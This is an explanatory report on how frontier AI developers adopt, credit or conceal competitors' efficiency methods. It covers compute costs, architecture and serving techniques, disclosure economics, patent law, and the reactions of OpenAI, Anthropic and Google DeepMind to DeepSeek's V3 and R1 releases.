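# How frontier AI developers disclose, credit and respond to competitors' efficiency innovations

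## What is an efficiency innovation, and how does it reach a rival?

An efficiency innovation is a method that lets an AI developer reach the same model quality with less computation, memory or money. The savings can come when the developer builds the model or when customers use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines efficiency more narrowly: one model is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute (computing resources).

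Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, have good reason to look for such methods, and they watch each other closely. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, or OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, finds a cheaper way to train or run a model, the others can adopt it and credit the source, use it without saying so, say they had it first, dispute where it came from, or lower their prices. How much outsiders can learn about that choice depends on which cost the method reduces and how the method reached the rival.

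### Training, inference and what they cost

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and training sets their values. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In shorter stages that follow, developers train the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request.

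Engineers measure the computation used in training and inference in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and inference takes about two. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training text would need roughly 2×10^26 FLOP to train, and about two trillion FLOP for each token it processes in use.

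Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars by dividing the FLOP by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. The actual rate is below the chip's peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For Nvidia's H800 chip, they assume a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, of which pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At a quarter of the peak and $2 an hour, the invented run takes about 225 million chip-hours and costs about $450 million.

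That sum covers only the run that produces the finished model. It leaves out earlier spending on small-scale experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the developer never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. A developer can therefore state the cost of a training run truthfully and still leave out most of what the model cost to develop.

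The research group Epoch AI has also split the spending of three developers between R&D and inference. It took the figures for Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from press reports, and those for the two Chinese companies from their listing documents.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | All expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
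| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $314 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $312 million |

Compute accounts for more than half of the spending in every row, and most of that compute goes to R&D. Anthropic's IPO filing is consistent with this pattern. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

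### Where the savings come from

Some savings come from the architecture, the model's internal design. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts divides much of the model into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The model has much of the capacity of a large model but requires only the arithmetic of a smaller one. All the experts still have to stay loaded in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

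Memory also limits long conversations. To produce each new token, a model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it has computed for every earlier token. Storing them in a KV cache avoids computing them again, but the cache grows with the text. Suppose a hypothetical model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads (the units that relate one token to the others), and each head stores a key and a value of 128 two-byte numbers per token. Each token would then take up 2.6 megabytes, and a document of 100,000 tokens would take up 262 gigabytes, more than three H800 chips can hold. If each group of eight heads shared one key and one value, the document would take up 33 gigabytes, and the same machines could serve many more people at once. DeepSeek's cache designs also reduce memory use, but by other methods.

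Developers can also make training more efficient without changing the architecture. An optimizer is the rule by which the software adjusts the parameters after each batch, and a good one reaches the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text) in fewer steps. Cleaner or better chosen data can have a similar effect. Lower numerical precision instead lets the chip perform more operations per second. Denain and Wu assume a rate of 1.513×10^15 when the software represents numbers with 8 bits, about 50% more than with 16. If the chips stayed equally busy, the hypothetical $450 million run would then cost a little under $300 million. Its FLOP count would not change, so a measure of efficiency based only on FLOP would miss this saving.

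Developers can make serving, or answering customers' requests, more efficient without a new model. A server can process many requests in one batch, fetching the parameters from memory once for the whole batch. It can also reuse the cache for a long instruction that thousands of requests share. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

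These savings arrive at different speeds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a better training algorithm goes into the next pretraining run, while more efficient inference can lower costs immediately. A rival can likewise try a serving technique on the model it already sells, but a new architecture will usually have to wait for its next model.

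### Banking the saving or spending it

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model finds a mixture-of-experts design that uses only 250 billion parameters for each token and reaches the same quality with the same training text. Training would then take a quarter of the compute, 5×10^25 FLOP instead of 2×10^26, and the cost would drop from about $450 million to about $110 million. The smaller run may also fall below a legal compute threshold.

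With that saving, the developer can train the model it had planned and have about $340 million left for experiments, lower prices or profit. Or it can run the new method on the full 2×10^26 FLOP and get a model that would have needed 8×10^26 FLOP with the old method. Researchers call this larger number the run's effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods. The developer can also choose something in between. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs half the original budget and still has twice the original effective compute.

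If a developer spends what it saves through an efficiency innovation, its total spending doesn't fall. Steady or rising spending is therefore not evidence that it has failed to find an innovation or borrow one from a rival. The industry as a whole seems to spend what it saves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year. Over a similar period, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Total budgets have also risen. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter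 of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Part of that money serves a growing number of customers, so not all of it is savings put back into stronger models.

The factor of four in the example could also vary with the size of the training run used to measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that a company would train its 2026 model, then use the scaling curve of its 2025 methods (the relation between compute and performance) to estimate how much compute they would have needed for the same result. In Davidson's made-up example, the 2026 model takes 3×10^25 FLOP and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of a little over threefold. But many methods help more in larger runs. If the company had tried the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, it might have found that the old methods needed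 2.5×10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5. In another made-up example, a mixture of experts saves about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and about three-quarters at 10^25.

The benefit of some efficiency innovations appears to depend heavily on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. The other was a new balance between model size and the amount of training text. The estimate relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments. If it is roughly right, the same method can produce a large gain for a developer with a huge training budget and little for one with a small budget, so a rival cannot assume that it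 will get the gain the inventor announced.

### How a method travels

The most open route is a paper or technical report. It has a date and a list of authors, so anyone can establish who published what and when. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that large developers read this literature, so ideas flow from companies with little compute to companies with a lot, as well as the other way. But outsiders cannot tell whether another company then used the method unless that company publishes too.

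Open weights, the release of a model's learned parameters, also expose its architecture, because outsiders need to know the model's layers, experts and cache layout to run it. They can then compare these with an earlier model's. Outsiders can learn much less from the files about the training data or the optimizer. The comparison also requires both designs to be open, so a closed developer, one that sells access to its models without releasing weights or full design, can take an architecture from an open model and leave outsiders nothing to compare.

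Researchers also spread methods when they change employers or gossip. Public profiles often show job moves, such as one from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI (an example from Epoch AI), but they don't show what the researcher remembered or what the new employer did with it.

Shared suppliers are a less obvious channel. Developers buy chips from the same few manufacturers, build on the same software libraries and hire the same contractors to produce training data. A supplier that has solved a problem for one customer may offer the solution to the next. Some suppliers are themselves rivals. SpaceX, whose AI division trains its own frontier models, leases data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, though such leases are not evidence that any method changed hands. Anyone can see an improvement that a supplier adds to a public library, but private engineering support leaves no public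 record.

A rival can also learn from a model's outputs through distillation. It sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for this practice. In the older technical sense, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but a company selling access to a closed model normally gives customers little more than the text. The looser meaning is now the usual one.

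Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's weak guess is that it cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. When smaller models from the Qwen family trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. A rival can gain abilities this way without learning how the first developer trained its model efficiently, or whether it did. The best evidence of distillation is in the logs of the developer that sells access to the model, and the public sees only what that developer decides to release.

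Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that an innovation is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. There is no sharp line between cases like these and independent rediscovery, where two groups with the same literature and the same hardware constraints arrive at the same solution. Dated experiment logs could be used to distinguish rediscovery from unacknowledged borrowing, but companies keep them private.

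Followers should save money because they can skip experiments that the leader has already paid for, but the companies' accounts only weakly support this. Denain and Wu reason that a follower should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to it, and Denain and Wu draw no conclusion from three companies. A follower that knows a method still needs time to use it. Epoch AI allows perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader makes further progress.

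### Disclosure, attribution and response

Disclosure means a developer describing its own method, for instance by publishing how it trained a model or by releasing the weights. Attribution means naming the source of a borrowed method, as when a technical report cites the rival whose cache design the model uses. A response is a public reaction to a rival's method or results, such as an executive's comment, a rebuttal, or a price cut that the company says is due to competition.

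Disclosure, credit and response can each happen without the others. A developer may describe its architecture in full without saying where the idea came from. An executive may praise a rival's engineering on the day of a release and never say whether the company will use it. A price cut without a stated reason is hard to classify, because its timing may suggest a reaction to a rival even if cheaper chips or a better serving method would have led to the same cut. A developer that worked out a method alone has nobody to credit, and outsiders can't distinguish its silence from that of a developer that copied.

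## What does a developer gain or lose by adopting, crediting or hiding a rival's method?

Economists have studied for decades how companies profit from inventions that others could copy. Most of their evidence comes from manufacturing and very little from AI, but AI developers face the same basic pressures.

### Adopting a rival's method

A published method takes far more work to use than to read. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so firms that do their own R&D make better use of other people's. An engineer who has built a KV cache can judge from a paper whether a new cache design would suit the company's chips. The colleagues who build the new version also need enough background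 to follow that engineer's explanation. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a group with too much specialised knowledge in common may stop taking in outside ideas, which is known as the "not-invented-here" syndrome.

Copying was expensive in older industries too. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 R&D executives in 130 lines of American manufacturing. The executives rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of licensing, publications and hiring the rival's staff. In 110 of 127 lines of business, the median estimate was that duplicating a competitor's major unpatented process would cost more than half of the inventor's R&D spending. The executives usually estimated that it would take one to three years. AI developers have moved faster, as they did after OpenAI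 released o1.

Much of the cost of adopting a method is the compute needed to test it. A small experiment may not show whether the method will help, because the gain can depend on the size of the training run. For the hypothetical developer whose final training run costs $450 million, a trial at a tenth of that size would cost $45 million, and the developer might need a second trial with its old method for comparison. Epoch AI suggests that frontier developers may stick to familiar recipes because a failure costs more when the run is larger. By contrast, a developer can test a serving technique on a small share of its traffic and stop if the answers get worse.

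### Keeping a method secret

A developer that finds a cheaper method would have difficulty selling it to rivals, for reasons Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. In Arrow's disclosure paradox, a buyer can't judge what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no reason to pay. Suppose a developer offers a rival a new cache design for $500 million. The rival will ask how the design works, and an answer detailed enough to justify the price may be detailed enough for the rival's engineers to start building it. Even if the developer finds one buyer, that buyer can reproduce the information at little cost and resell it, unless the law prevents it.

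So the owner may do best to keep the method secret and use it in its own work. Arrow pointed out that secrecy also gives only partial protection, because using information productively reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

Firms nevertheless rely heavily on secrecy, especially for processes. On a scale from one to seven, executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated the effectiveness of patents in protecting a new process at 3.5, secrecy at 4.3 and lead time at 5.1. For new products, they rated secrecy at 3.6 and patents at 4.3. Secrecy probably works better for processes because a company wants customers to see and handle its products but can keep its processes hidden inside the factory. A closed developer's efficiency innovations are processes, since customers receive text and never see how the servers produced it, but releasing a model's weights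 makes its architecture part of the product.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000), a later survey of 1,478 R&D laboratories, found even more reliance on secrecy. It compared answers from 1994 with those Levin and colleagues had collected in 1983. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting processes in 12 of 33 matching industries in the earlier survey and in 31 in the later one. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Respondents who had decided against a patent most often said that rivals could legally invent around it, and 24 percent said their main reason was the information disclosed in the application.

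In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, from data on 100 American firms, that the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. A developer weighing secrecy against publication should therefore count the value of perhaps one year of exclusive use, which can still be worth billions of dollars to a company with a large inference bill.

Competition can also serve as an excuse for secrecy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that companies may claim trade secrecy to escape scrutiny, and that regulators should not accept such claims at face value. They write mainly about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, but an AI developer could likewise cite competition when it would just prefer not to say whose method it uses.

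### Patents and trade secrets

In the United States, a company can infringe a patent it does not know about, even if it came up with the invention independently. But its knowledge can affect the damages, which the Patent Act allows a court to raise to as much as three times the original amount. In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the Supreme Court said that courts should generally reserve such increases for egregious conduct, typically deliberate infringement, and should look at what the infringer knew when it acted. Knowing about a patent does not automatically lead to higher damages, but a company that did not know about it has a much better defence against an increase. Some companies have told their engineers not to read competitors' patents for this reason.

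A developer may adopt a method from a freely available paper and later find that it is patented, because American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent and the patent office normally keeps an application confidential for 18 months. If the developer had credited the paper, that credit would help the patent owner show where the method came from, though it would not prove that the developer knew of a patent. Open-source licences reduce the risk to varying degrees. The Apache 2.0 licence includes a patent licence for the code it covers, while the MIT licence does not mention patents.

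A developer that publishes a method loses trade secret protection for everything in the paper. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because it is not generally known. The Act does not treat independent derivation or reverse engineering as improper means of acquiring a secret, so a rival that works out the same method itself does not violate the Act.

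Using a rival's unpublished method carries more risk than using a published one. If an engineer takes an unpublished training recipe to a new employer, the old employer may have a legal claim, and the new employer would come close to confessing if it publicly credited the source. A developer can cite a paper much more safely than it can thank a rival's former employee. Public credits will therefore come disproportionately from legally safe borrowing, which makes them a poor sample of borrowing as a whole.

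### Why some developers publish

A developer may still benefit from publishing a method that would save its competitors money. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) calls this free revealing, which means that the innovator voluntarily gives up its intellectual property rights and gives everyone access without charge. The paper argues that the innovator can profit even when direct rivals benefit, because it may gain a reputation, get improvements from others, or see its own design become an informal standard. IBM, for instance, had the first process for making chips with copper connections. After a delay, it shared more and more of the details because equipment makers would build the machines it needed only if they could sell them to the whole industry.

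Harhoff and colleagues express the trade-off in a model with two competing firms, one of which has made an innovation. Kept secret, the innovation is worth δ to that firm. If the firm reveals it, a manufacturer can improve it, raising its value by a fraction μ, and sell the improved version to both firms at a cost of c each. The competitor gets only a fraction γ of the benefit, because the innovation suits the innovator's operations best. For every dollar of benefit to the competitor, the innovator loses α dollars. Provided the competitor would buy the improved version, revealing pays if:

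γ < (μ − c/δ) / (α(1 + μ))

Suppose the manufacturer doubles the innovation's value (μ = 1) and adoption costs a quarter of the original value. If the innovator loses 50 cents for every dollar its competitor gains, revealing the innovation is profitable as long as the competitor gets less than 75 percent of the benefit. If the innovator loses the full dollar, the limit drops to 37.5 percent. In both cases the competitor must get more than 25 percent, or it won't buy the improved version and the manufacturer won't make it.

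A firm can also reveal some of its work and protect the rest. Henkel (2006), in *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, studied firms that adapt Linux for use inside other devices. On average, these firms revealed about half of the code they had developed, though the share varied widely, and other firms gave them informal development help in return. Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) describe selective revealing as voluntarily waiving legal protection. In separate work, Henkel modeled two firms that need the same two technologies but value them differently, and found that voluntary revealing can arise in equilibrium.

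DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also disclose selectively: they have released model weights and described their architectures and training methods in technical reports, but have kept their full training datasets private. Recruitment is one plausible motive for publishing. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. DeepSeek can offer researchers the chance to publish widely read papers in place of higher pay. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company lost little by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that the advantage of staying closed would be temporary. His remarks are consistent with a recruitment motive, although an employer trying to attract researchers would also have reason to make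 them.

A developer gets practical help when others adopt its method. If many companies use DeepSeek's cache design, maintainers of open inference software have a reason to write fast code for it, and chip makers have a reason to support it well. They then fill the manufacturer's role in the model, and DeepSeek gets the improvements without paying for the work.

Publishing can also weaken the market for rivals' paid models. With free weights and a published serving method, any cloud company can offer the model at close to the cost of running it, which limits what closed developers can charge for similar models. A developer that earns little from selling access (a low α in the model's terms) has less to lose from this than OpenAI or Anthropic. We can only guess whether DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes to weaken rivals' sales, but the pressure on prices would exist either way.

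These incentives change with a company's position. According to Epoch AI, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. By April 2026 Alibaba appeared to be moving towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive had argued publicly for open models in 2024, but the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and "eventually" offer open versions. So a developer's past openness is weak evidence of what it will do with its next efficient method.

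### What credit costs and what it earns

None of these studies measures what a developer loses by crediting a rival, but the economics suggests that it loses an information advantage. Although the method is already public, competitors may not know that it works at the scale of a frontier model. Researchers publish far more methods than any developer can afford to test in large runs. If a leading developer names the one it chose, its competitors can avoid some failed tests and perhaps a trial costing tens of millions of dollars.

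A developer that credits a rival also concedes that somebody else had the idea first. This may be awkward for a company that tells investors and recruits that it leads the field. It may be more awkward if the company was working on the same idea before the rival published, because naming the rival would suggest that the company had followed, and if it claimed independent discovery, it could expect to be asked for proof.

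A developer that credits a rival's method earns some goodwill among researchers, who may be more willing to join it or share their own work. It also avoids being exposed later for hiding where the method came from. A developer that releases weights loses less by giving credit, because outsiders can see the architecture anyway.

Some developers value credit enough to require it. The licence for Moonshot's K2 model, released in 2025, requires companies to display the name "Kimi K2" in any product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence applies only to companies that use the weights, so it does not bind a company that reads the technical report and builds the same method into its own model.

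### A worked example

Suppose a closed developer spends $10 billion a year on inference and a rival publishes a method that would cut that spending by 30 percent, or $3 billion. If the developer is short of chips, it can instead serve about 43 percent more requests for the same money. Its engineers also find an improvement that saves another $500 million. Testing and adopting the method costs $200 million.

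The developer can use the rival's method and its own improvement without disclosing either, credit the rival but keep the improvement secret, or publish the improvement, which also means naming the method it builds on. In this hypothetical example, crediting the rival leads competitors to adopt the rival's method sooner and cut their prices, which costs the developer $300 million. This figure is invented, as are the other amounts in the table, which are for the first year and in millions of dollars.

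| | Silent use | Credited use | Published improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from the rival's method | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Saving from the developer's improvement | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Testing and adoption | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Competitors adopt the rival's method sooner | 0 | −300 | −300 |
| Competitors adopt the improvement | 0 | 0 | −250 |
| Recruitment and goodwill | 0 | 100 | 200 |
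| Further improvements by outsiders | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Net gain** | **3,300** | **3,100** | **3,050** |

Silence is the most valuable option here, mainly because it avoids the $300 million loss from alerting competitors. If the rival has already shown with its own large model that the method works, competitors will adopt it whatever the developer says, and that loss disappears. Credited use then ranks first at $3.4 billion, followed by publication at $3.35 billion and silence at $3.3 billion.

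A patent could make silence the best choice again. Suppose the rival holds one and a court would award $150 million for a year's use, or $450 million if it tripled the damages. If an acknowledgement adds 50 percentage points to the chance of tripling, its expected cost is $150 million. That reduces the value of credited use to $3.25 billion and of publication to $3.2 billion, both below the value of silence.

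Publication becomes the best choice if outsiders' improvements are worth more than $350 million, rather than the table's $100 million. That is more likely for a method that many companies run on the same open software than for one that depends on a single developer's private systems. Silence also becomes less attractive if the borrowing might be exposed. If there is a 30 percent chance that a former employee reveals it, and the damage to the developer's reputation would cost $1 billion, the expected value of silence falls to $3 billion, below both alternatives.

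Adoption is worth at least $3 billion in all these cases, while the choice between silence, credit and publication changes the result by at most $250 million. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason to use the method than to disclose or hide its use. If the saving is real at the developer's scale, outsiders should expect the developer to adopt the method even if it never mentions the rival.

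## How did American developers respond to DeepSeek in January 2025?

DeepSeek published a detailed report on its V3 model in December 2024, and few people outside the field noticed. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Within a week its app was the top free download in Apple's App Store, and on 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented over the next two weeks.

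### What DeepSeek had disclosed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which process each token. DeepSeek used multi-head latent attention (MLA) to shrink the key-value (KV) cache. For each token, the model compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads into one short vector. It stores that vector with a small key that records the token's position, and later computes attention from the two. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction in cache size at about 93 percent. DeepSeek had introduced MLA with its V2 model in May 2024, so by January 2025 rivals had had eight months to study it.

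Another method keeps the experts evenly busy. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a bias for each expert that affected only which experts the router picked. After every training step, the software slightly lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and scheduled the work so that chips could keep computing while they exchanged data.

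Training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for the final stages. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the figure estimates what renting the computing time would have cost rather than what DeepSeek spent. The report states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

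DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. Training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens requires about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. To finish in the reported pretraining time, each chip would have needed to average about 35 percent of its 16-bit peak, or a smaller share of its higher 8-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. Neither calculation proves that DeepSeek reported its run accurately, because outsiders can count the parameters in the released weights but cannot verify the number of training tokens.

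DeepSeek was just as open about how it trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the usual training on worked examples. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks them. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate these scores. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

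### The replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on the evening of 27 January. In a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, he singled out what DeepSeek could deliver for the price, promised "much better models" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. He did not mention any of DeepSeek's methods or say whether OpenAI would use them.

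Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek in a post and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that led OpenAI to o1. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a round-up of reactions from that week, reproduces the post. Chen thought the public reaction was overblown, especially about cost. He argued that developers could now improve a model through either pretraining or reasoning, which made a given ability cheaper to reach, and said OpenAI intended to put more compute into both. He added that a developer able to serve a model cheaply could not necessarily build a better one.

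In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", citing its management of the KV cache and its success in pushing mixture of experts further than before. But he argued that V3's low cost was roughly what anyone following the trend should have expected, and that R1 essentially replicated o1. He wrote the essay mainly to defend American export controls on chips, which gave him a reason, besides competition, to present DeepSeek's results as unsurprising.

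In Paris on 9 February, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called DeepSeek's model "probably the best work" to come out of China but said it contained no new scientific advance, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*. The next day he told Bloomberg Television that the claim that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million was exaggerated, because the company seemed to have reported only the cost of the final training round (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). DeepSeek had itself said in December that the figure covered only that round. In the same interview, Hassabis said Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's model and added, "We just don't talk about it very much."

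Hassabis gave no figures, so outsiders could not test the claim. Patel and colleagues had pointed out that Google was already selling a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, for less than R1. The lower price is some evidence of cheap inference, but a company can set a low price for other reasons, and a model's price reveals little about its training cost.

### Was V3 on the expected trend?

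Amodei based his argument on a guess that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost 1.68-fold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, so by January 2025 an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. Amodei also judged V3 to be weaker by a factor of about two in compute. Combining a fourfold drop with this twofold difference, he considered it normal for V3 to cost about eight times less than the American models.

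Amodei wrote that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to give an exact figure. V3 was 3.6 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $20 million, 5.4 times cheaper if it cost $30 million, and nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million. The first two ratios are below the eightfold difference he considered on trend, which would support his conclusion that DeepSeek was on trend at best, but the third is slightly above it.

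The expected saving is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei compares V3 with American models seven to ten months older, and a trend of fourfold savings a year would give less than a fourfold saving over that period. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Cost decline per year | V3 compared with Sonnet | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's own calculation | Weaker by a factor of two | 8× |
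| 4×, over 7 to 10 months | Weaker by a factor of two | 4.5× to 6.3× |
| 4×, over 7 to 10 months | Equally good | 2.2× to 3.2× |
| 6×, over 7 to 10 months | Weaker by a factor of two | 5.7× to 8.9× |
| 1.68×, over 7 to 10 months | Weaker by a factor of two | 2.7× to 3.1× |

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 was on trend assuming a fourfold improvement a year, slightly behind assuming sixfold, and well ahead assuming 1.68-fold. If the two models were equally good, V3 was ahead of the fourfold trend too.

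A single factor for quality can only be rough, because the models' relative performance varied by task. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 39.2 percent on AIME 2024 against 16.0 percent for the October 2024 version of Sonnet, but 42.0 percent against Sonnet's 50.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Amodei acknowledged that the scaling-curve analysis was oversimplified and that the models had different strengths.

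In the essay, Amodei does not give Sonnet's size, its chip-hours or the price Anthropic paid for them, or say whether his figure for Sonnet covers the same training stages as DeepSeek's. If Anthropic paid $3 an hour, a $30 million run would have taken 10 million chip-hours, and V3 would have used 3.6 times fewer, instead of 5.4 times fewer. The claim that V3 was roughly on trend holds under many reasonable assumptions. But Amodei also thought V3 was probably behind the trend, and outsiders cannot judge that without the number he withheld.

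He was also unclear about what Anthropic would do with DeepSeek's methods. He wrote that American companies would soon match the cost reduction, but not by copying DeepSeek. He also expected Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's innovations soon, and American labs to apply any they had not already discovered. These statements are consistent if American labs already had most of the methods, but the essay does not identify any that Anthropic had.

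### Who had the ideas first?

Chen's post implied that OpenAI had the ideas first and stated that DeepSeek had found them independently. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, so it had a working reasoning model earlier. But Chen did not list the core ideas, and OpenAI had not published o1's training recipe, so nobody outside the company could compare it with R1's.

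Some evidence supports DeepSeek's independence. Its researchers published the group-scoring method, which became part of R1's training, in early 2024, months before o1 appeared. That doesn't establish whether DeepSeek would have trained R1 the same way without knowing that o1 worked. Chen's acknowledgement also supports DeepSeek's independence somewhat, because it was inconvenient for OpenAI, which was reportedly investigating whether a group tied to DeepSeek had obtained outputs from OpenAI's models.

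The general idea of using automatically checked rewards was older than either model. One researcher quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* had experimented with it since 2019, starting with OpenAI's early GPT models, and thought it now worked because the underlying models had improved. If so, the important discovery was that a familiar method works when the base model is strong enough. R1-Zero was the clearest public demonstration of this, but Amodei's essay doesn't mention it. One commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big labs or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down.

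Google's claim is easier to check because it concerns published work. Hassabis said that DeepSeek had used known techniques, many of them invented at Google and DeepMind, and cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system (TMTPost, *DeepMind CEO Praises DeepSeek but Calls Hype Overblown*, 2025). The V3 report partly supports his claim, since it cites papers by Google researchers for the transformer and for earlier mixture-of-experts designs. However, it cites DeepSeek's own papers for MLA and the new balancing method.

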